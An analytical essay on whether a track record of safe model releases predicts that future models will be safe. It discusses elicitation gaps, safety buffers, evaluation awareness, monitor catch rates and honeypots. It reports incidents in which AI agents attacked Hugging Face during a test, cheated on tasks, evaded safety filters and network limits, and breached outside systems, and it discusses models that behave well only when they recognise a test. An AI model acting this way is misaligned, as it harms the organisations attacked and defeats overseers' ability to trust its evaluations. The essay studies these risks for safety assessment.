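A record of past releases helps people plan for abilities that models already have. It is tempting to go further and treat a good record as evidence about models that nobody has built yet. If each release has tested as safe as the one before it, or safer, the next one should be safe too. Written out, the argument has five premises:

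1. Successive releases have tested as safe, or as safer than their predecessors.
2. Tests show the most that a model can do.
3. Warning signs appear in weaker models before a stronger one becomes dangerous.
4. Models act in tests as they do in use.
5. Risk rises and falls with the property that the tests measure.

Anthropic used a careful version of this argument in July 2026, when it rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low. Alignment risk is the risk that a model does serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions, rather than through misuse. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as very low risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. An argument that a more capable future model will be safe would also have to predict how its new abilities will affect risk.

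*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this conclusion also held for future models within a specified scope. Limiting the scope makes the inference more defensible, because the record is better evidence about models that closely resemble those already tested.

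### What a run of harmless releases can show

Suppose a developer has released 20 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release had carried a 14% chance of one, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 20 without a catastrophe. The count alone can't rule out a risk that nobody would accept. The true risk so far was probably much lower, but the reasons to think so come from what people know about the models.

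The calculation also assumes that all 20 releases were equally risky. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising until something goes wrong. On this view, the absence of a disaster is only modest evidence that the risk is low. It is hard to check whether capabilities are outpacing alignment, but the point about evidence holds either way, because if all 20 models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, there would have been none however badly they behaved.

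Test results are better evidence than a count of disasters, but whether a release is "safer" depends on the test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. The system card reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared in tests of coding and computer use. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The public record also leaves out models that developers hold back, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

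The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons for thinking it very unlikely that the company's models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. The February edition also cited this experience. The other three reasons are experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests.

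Several reasons to think a model is safe are stronger than one only if they don't always fail together. Suppose two checks would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss it 4% of the time, but if they tend to miss the same models, the figure could be as high as 20%. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would weaken the evidence from alignment tests and much of the evidence from earlier models, which also came partly from tests.

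### Whether a failed test shows that a model lacks an ability

In the notation used earlier, S(m, c) is the score of model m under conditions c. The most that the model can do is its highest score under any conditions, and the score in a particular test can't be higher than that:

S(m, c₁) ≤ max over all c of S(m, c)

A success therefore proves that the model can do the task in at least one way, provided that it didn't remember the answer or trick the grader. But a failure doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, because it might have succeeded under other conditions.

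Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on only 5% of one group of tasks when researchers first tested it. With a new harness, the same model succeeded on 71% in a single attempt and on 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had taken 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its single-attempt success rate by a factor of 14.

Small improvements in separate skills can also add up to a large improvement on a task that needs all of them. If a task has five steps that must all go right, a model that manages each step 60% of the time completes the task 8% of the time, while one that manages each step 90% of the time completes it 59% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task could pick up what it lacks from information it encounters along the way.

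The premise is easiest to defend for misuse. Evaluators only need to find what an attacker could get out of a model, which may fall short of the model's true limit. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune it. These advantages largely disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. They also don't help with a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester brought out.

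Anthropic's biology tests of Opus 5 show that it is hard to estimate the most a model can do, even with good access to it. Anthropic ran the automated tests on several snapshots of the model, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 less capable in ways that matter for biological risk, partly because of a trial in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17, and another delivered none and produced no output for the last eight hours.

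thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that no sensible user would sit and watch a model do nothing for eight hours of an expensive study. What matters for risk is how much a skilled person can get out of the model. That is a fair objection. The trial is some evidence that Opus 5 does worse when left alone, but it is much weaker evidence that a person working with it would get less done. It also compared one run with two, and used an early snapshot of Opus 5. Anthropic itself acknowledges that getting the most out of a model is error-prone even for experts, and that its time-limited tests may miss the risk from general improvements in a model's usefulness for research.

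A test that finds no dangerous ability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. If testers would find it nine times out of ten when it is present, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would find it only three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 15%. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's full abilities, so nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth.

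This is a strong reason not to call a model safe because it failed, but it doesn't make every failure weak evidence. Researchers could hide a known ability in a model and see how often a separate team finds it. That would give a rough detection rate for abilities people already understand, but not for abilities no human has, such as spotting a kind of security flaw nobody has thought of.

### Whether warning signs come first

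Developers want to stop before they build a dangerous model, so they look for *precursor capabilities*, which are easier abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The gap between the two is the *safety buffer*. According to Barnett and Thiergart, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discuss this idea explicitly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy rely on it implicitly.

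Let g be the size of the buffer in points on some test, and r the number of points that models gain per month. Evaluators test every Δ months, and the developer needs w months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test and nobody notices it until the next one. The buffer is large enough if

g/r ≥ Δ + w

Barnett and Thiergart describe three cases. The numbers here are invented. The developer tests every three months and takes two months to prepare safeguards, so it needs five months of warning.

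| Buffer | Pace | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 2 points a month | 6 months | The safeguards are ready in time |
| 12 points | 4 points a month | 3 months | The buffer is too small |
| 0 points | any | none | There is no buffer |

When the pace of progress doubles, the developer can still prepare in time by testing every month, since three months of warning then cover one month of waiting for the next test and two of preparation. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before, every buffer at the company lasts about half as long. But more frequent testing can't help when the precursor and the dangerous ability appear at the same time.

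That could happen if both share a cause, such as a new training method or a better way of prompting. Shevlane and colleagues mention that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that asking a model to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. They also warn that some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on smaller ones would give no sign of them.

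The best argument for warning signs is that some abilities require others. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, accept that a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests fit this pattern, because models could do many apprentice-level tasks before any completed an expert-level one.

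A general warning may still not show when a particular ability will arrive. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could find severe software flaws automatically and in large numbers. Scores on hacking tests had been rising for more than two years by then. A reader of those scores had good reason to expect stronger hacking abilities soon, but couldn't have predicted that this one would arrive in April 2026.

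*Declare and Justify* lists seven assumptions behind a forecast that the next model will be safe:

- Evaluators have considered every way in which the next model could cause harm.
- Their tests are a good measure of the precursors.
- The dangerous abilities really do require those precursors.
- The testers can bring out the precursors when a model has them.
- The buffer is large enough.
- Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and training methods as well as computing power.
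- Their forecasts from all this are accurate.

If each assumption had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be only 48%. If any were false, the argument would fail to show that the next model is safe, though the model might still be safe. Barnett and Thiergart think that forecasters might earn some trust by building a good track record. No such record existed when they wrote, and there may not be many model generations left to build one before models become dangerous.

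A warning after training may also come too late for risks from models acting on their own, because a developer can use a model internally long before releasing it. SiliconANGLE reported that by August, Anthropic's staff were already using the unreleased Model 2 heavily to write software and produce training data. A record of public releases can't show how such a model behaves until the company publishes its results.

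### Whether models act the same when nobody is testing them

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers often look for it in the reasoning a model writes before answering, so they miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

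Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, the misbehaviour rate that evaluators measure will fall by about a fifth, from 9.8% to 7.9%, even though the model's behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed.

An increase of this size can't explain every improvement. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the rate of destructive actions in tests fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. In the simple model above, evaluation awareness alone would produce this fall only if Mythos Preview recognised about 97% of the tests that the earlier model had not. That is possible if the tests are easy to spot, but real improvement more likely explains at least part of the fall. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its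 risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Monitoring real work avoids much of this problem. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found occasional attempts by the model to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to get into a service without permission. It reports that these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, or fewer than 100 per million, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. The attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at a goal of the model's own, and Anthropic found no malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight.

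This is the best evidence for the premise, but monitors miss things too. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an online summary of a METR study from May 2026, reports a catch rate of over 80% in artificial scenarios. If monitors also catch 80% of real attempts, the true number of attempts is only a quarter higher than the number caught. But real attempts may be harder to catch than staged ones, especially if the model tries to hide them.

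Some developers also test conduct with "honeypots", staged situations in which a model could apparently do harm without being caught. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a honeypot can reveal a badly behaved model but can't prove that a model is well behaved, because a sophisticated model may recognise the test. Shevlane and colleagues are concerned that if developers keep abandoning models that fail such tests, they may gradually favour training methods that produce models which only appear to be safe. Scores would then improve with each release even as this problem got worse.

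A model can also behave worse in tests than in ordinary use, which makes its test results look worse than they should. For example, it might mistake a real computer system for part of an exercise and do things to it that it would refuse to do in ordinary work. The mistake would not reduce the damage to the real system.

### Better alignment scores and a higher risk rating

A developer may measure a model's conduct correctly and still be unable to infer from it how much risk the model poses. Three of Anthropic's releases in 2026 did better on alignment tests than earlier models, but the company never lowered its rating of alignment risk.

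| Release | Alignment tests | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Better than earlier models on nearly every measure | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Best result so far on the behavioural audit | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Best result so far on the behavioural audit | Low |

In June, Anthropic likewise rated the alignment risk of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible".

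Anthropic is concerned about the danger from models that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive systems, and that have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and hide what they are doing. Reliance, access and these abilities all tend to increase as models become more useful, and a test of good conduct doesn't measure them.

The rate of destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8%, but the total number could still rise if people use the newer model more. Suppose people gave the older model 1,000 jobs in which it could destroy something valuable, and it did so in 250 of them. If people give the newer model 40,000 such jobs because it is so much better, it will do so in 320. Each mistake may also be more serious, because people trust the better model with more important systems.

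Ren and colleagues found that some safety tests mostly track general capability. A higher score on one of these tests may therefore even be a sign that a model could do more harm.

But better conduct reduces risk when everything else stays the same. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. A company that replaces an older model with Opus 5.5, in the same job and with the same access, therefore has some reason to expect fewer accidents. If the company gives the model more work because its conduct has improved, everything else is no longer the same.

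Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5, but it had already raised its overall rating in the August risk report, before Opus 5.5 came out. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during hacking tests. It didn't measure Opus 5.5 and find it more dangerous than Opus 5, so a tracker who plotted the two ratings as a trend would mistake Anthropic's greater uncertainty for a change in the models.

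### What earlier records had shown before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

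Earlier records suggest that an attack by agents trying to learn about a scoring system was consistent with what agents could already do and how they behaved. Hacking scores had been rising for years, and METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks so often that the model's time horizon was hard to state. URIBurner reports that METR studied agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, and found that they had cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks. METR also thought it plausible that the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission. These details are second-hand.

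The scale was much harder to foresee. Most tests in the record give one agent one task, and a score from such a test can't show what hundreds of agents will do once they find a way to communicate. Success rates and time horizons also don't measure whether agents will attack an outside company to understand a test.

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. According to URIBurner, METR's study analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. A reader in May would have had good reason to tighten security around agents in general, but not to expect an attack on this company in this month.

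Separate incidents involving Anthropic's models raise a similar question. On 30 July, the company disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to real computer systems without permission. A misconfigured outside evaluation environment had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had switched off their hacking safeguards for the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards.

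Anthropic therefore knew about the tendencies but underestimated what they could lead to. It also took time to find out what had happened. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty tests to April, so a count of known incidents in June would have made the models' record look better than it was. Opus 5's rating of "very low" came out six days before the disclosure.

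Both companies' incidents happened during testing. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that testing could be dangerous, since a badly managed test of whether a model can spread to other computers could end with the model actually spreading. A developer who tests whether the next model is safe must therefore also make sure that the test is safe.

### Weaker conclusions that survive

Evaluators can use a record of releases to forecast scores on the same test over a short period. The best ECI scores have been rising by about 15 points a year. If that continues for six months, the gain of 7.5 points should raise a score of 50% on the WeirdML test to about 65%. Evaluators would know within months whether the forecast was right. A series of such forecasts would give them the track record that Barnett and Thiergart found missing, but only for predicting scores, not harm.

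A demonstrated ability also sets a minimum for safeguards. If a model has broken into a certain kind of system in a test, its developer must at least guard against such break-ins. Barnett and Thiergart add that safeguards must go further, though nobody can say exactly how much further, because the model may be able to do more than the test showed. They therefore want developers to set danger thresholds well below the level at which they expect real harm. In their view, a test result can mark the latest point at which a developer must act, but waiting until then may be dangerous.

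A fast rise is a reason to test more often and prepare safeguards earlier, as the safety buffer calculation shows. A slow rise is a weaker reason to relax, because a sudden change could still follow.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart also propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind any safety claim that relies on tests, justify them, and let outside experts judge the justifications. They say development should stop if the tests reveal an unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. They believe that several of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so a government that enforced this rule strictly would probably halt work on the most advanced models now. A government unwilling to do that could still require developers to publish their assumptions, which would at least show outsiders where a safety claim is weakest.

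Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. Its August report lists its claims and several ways they could be wrong, including a sudden change in abilities or tendencies as models grow. It also had METR review the section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe this review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Barnett and Thiergart want auditors to have the same access to the models as the developer. With that access, reviewers could test whether the company's assumptions are true as well as judge its arguments for them.
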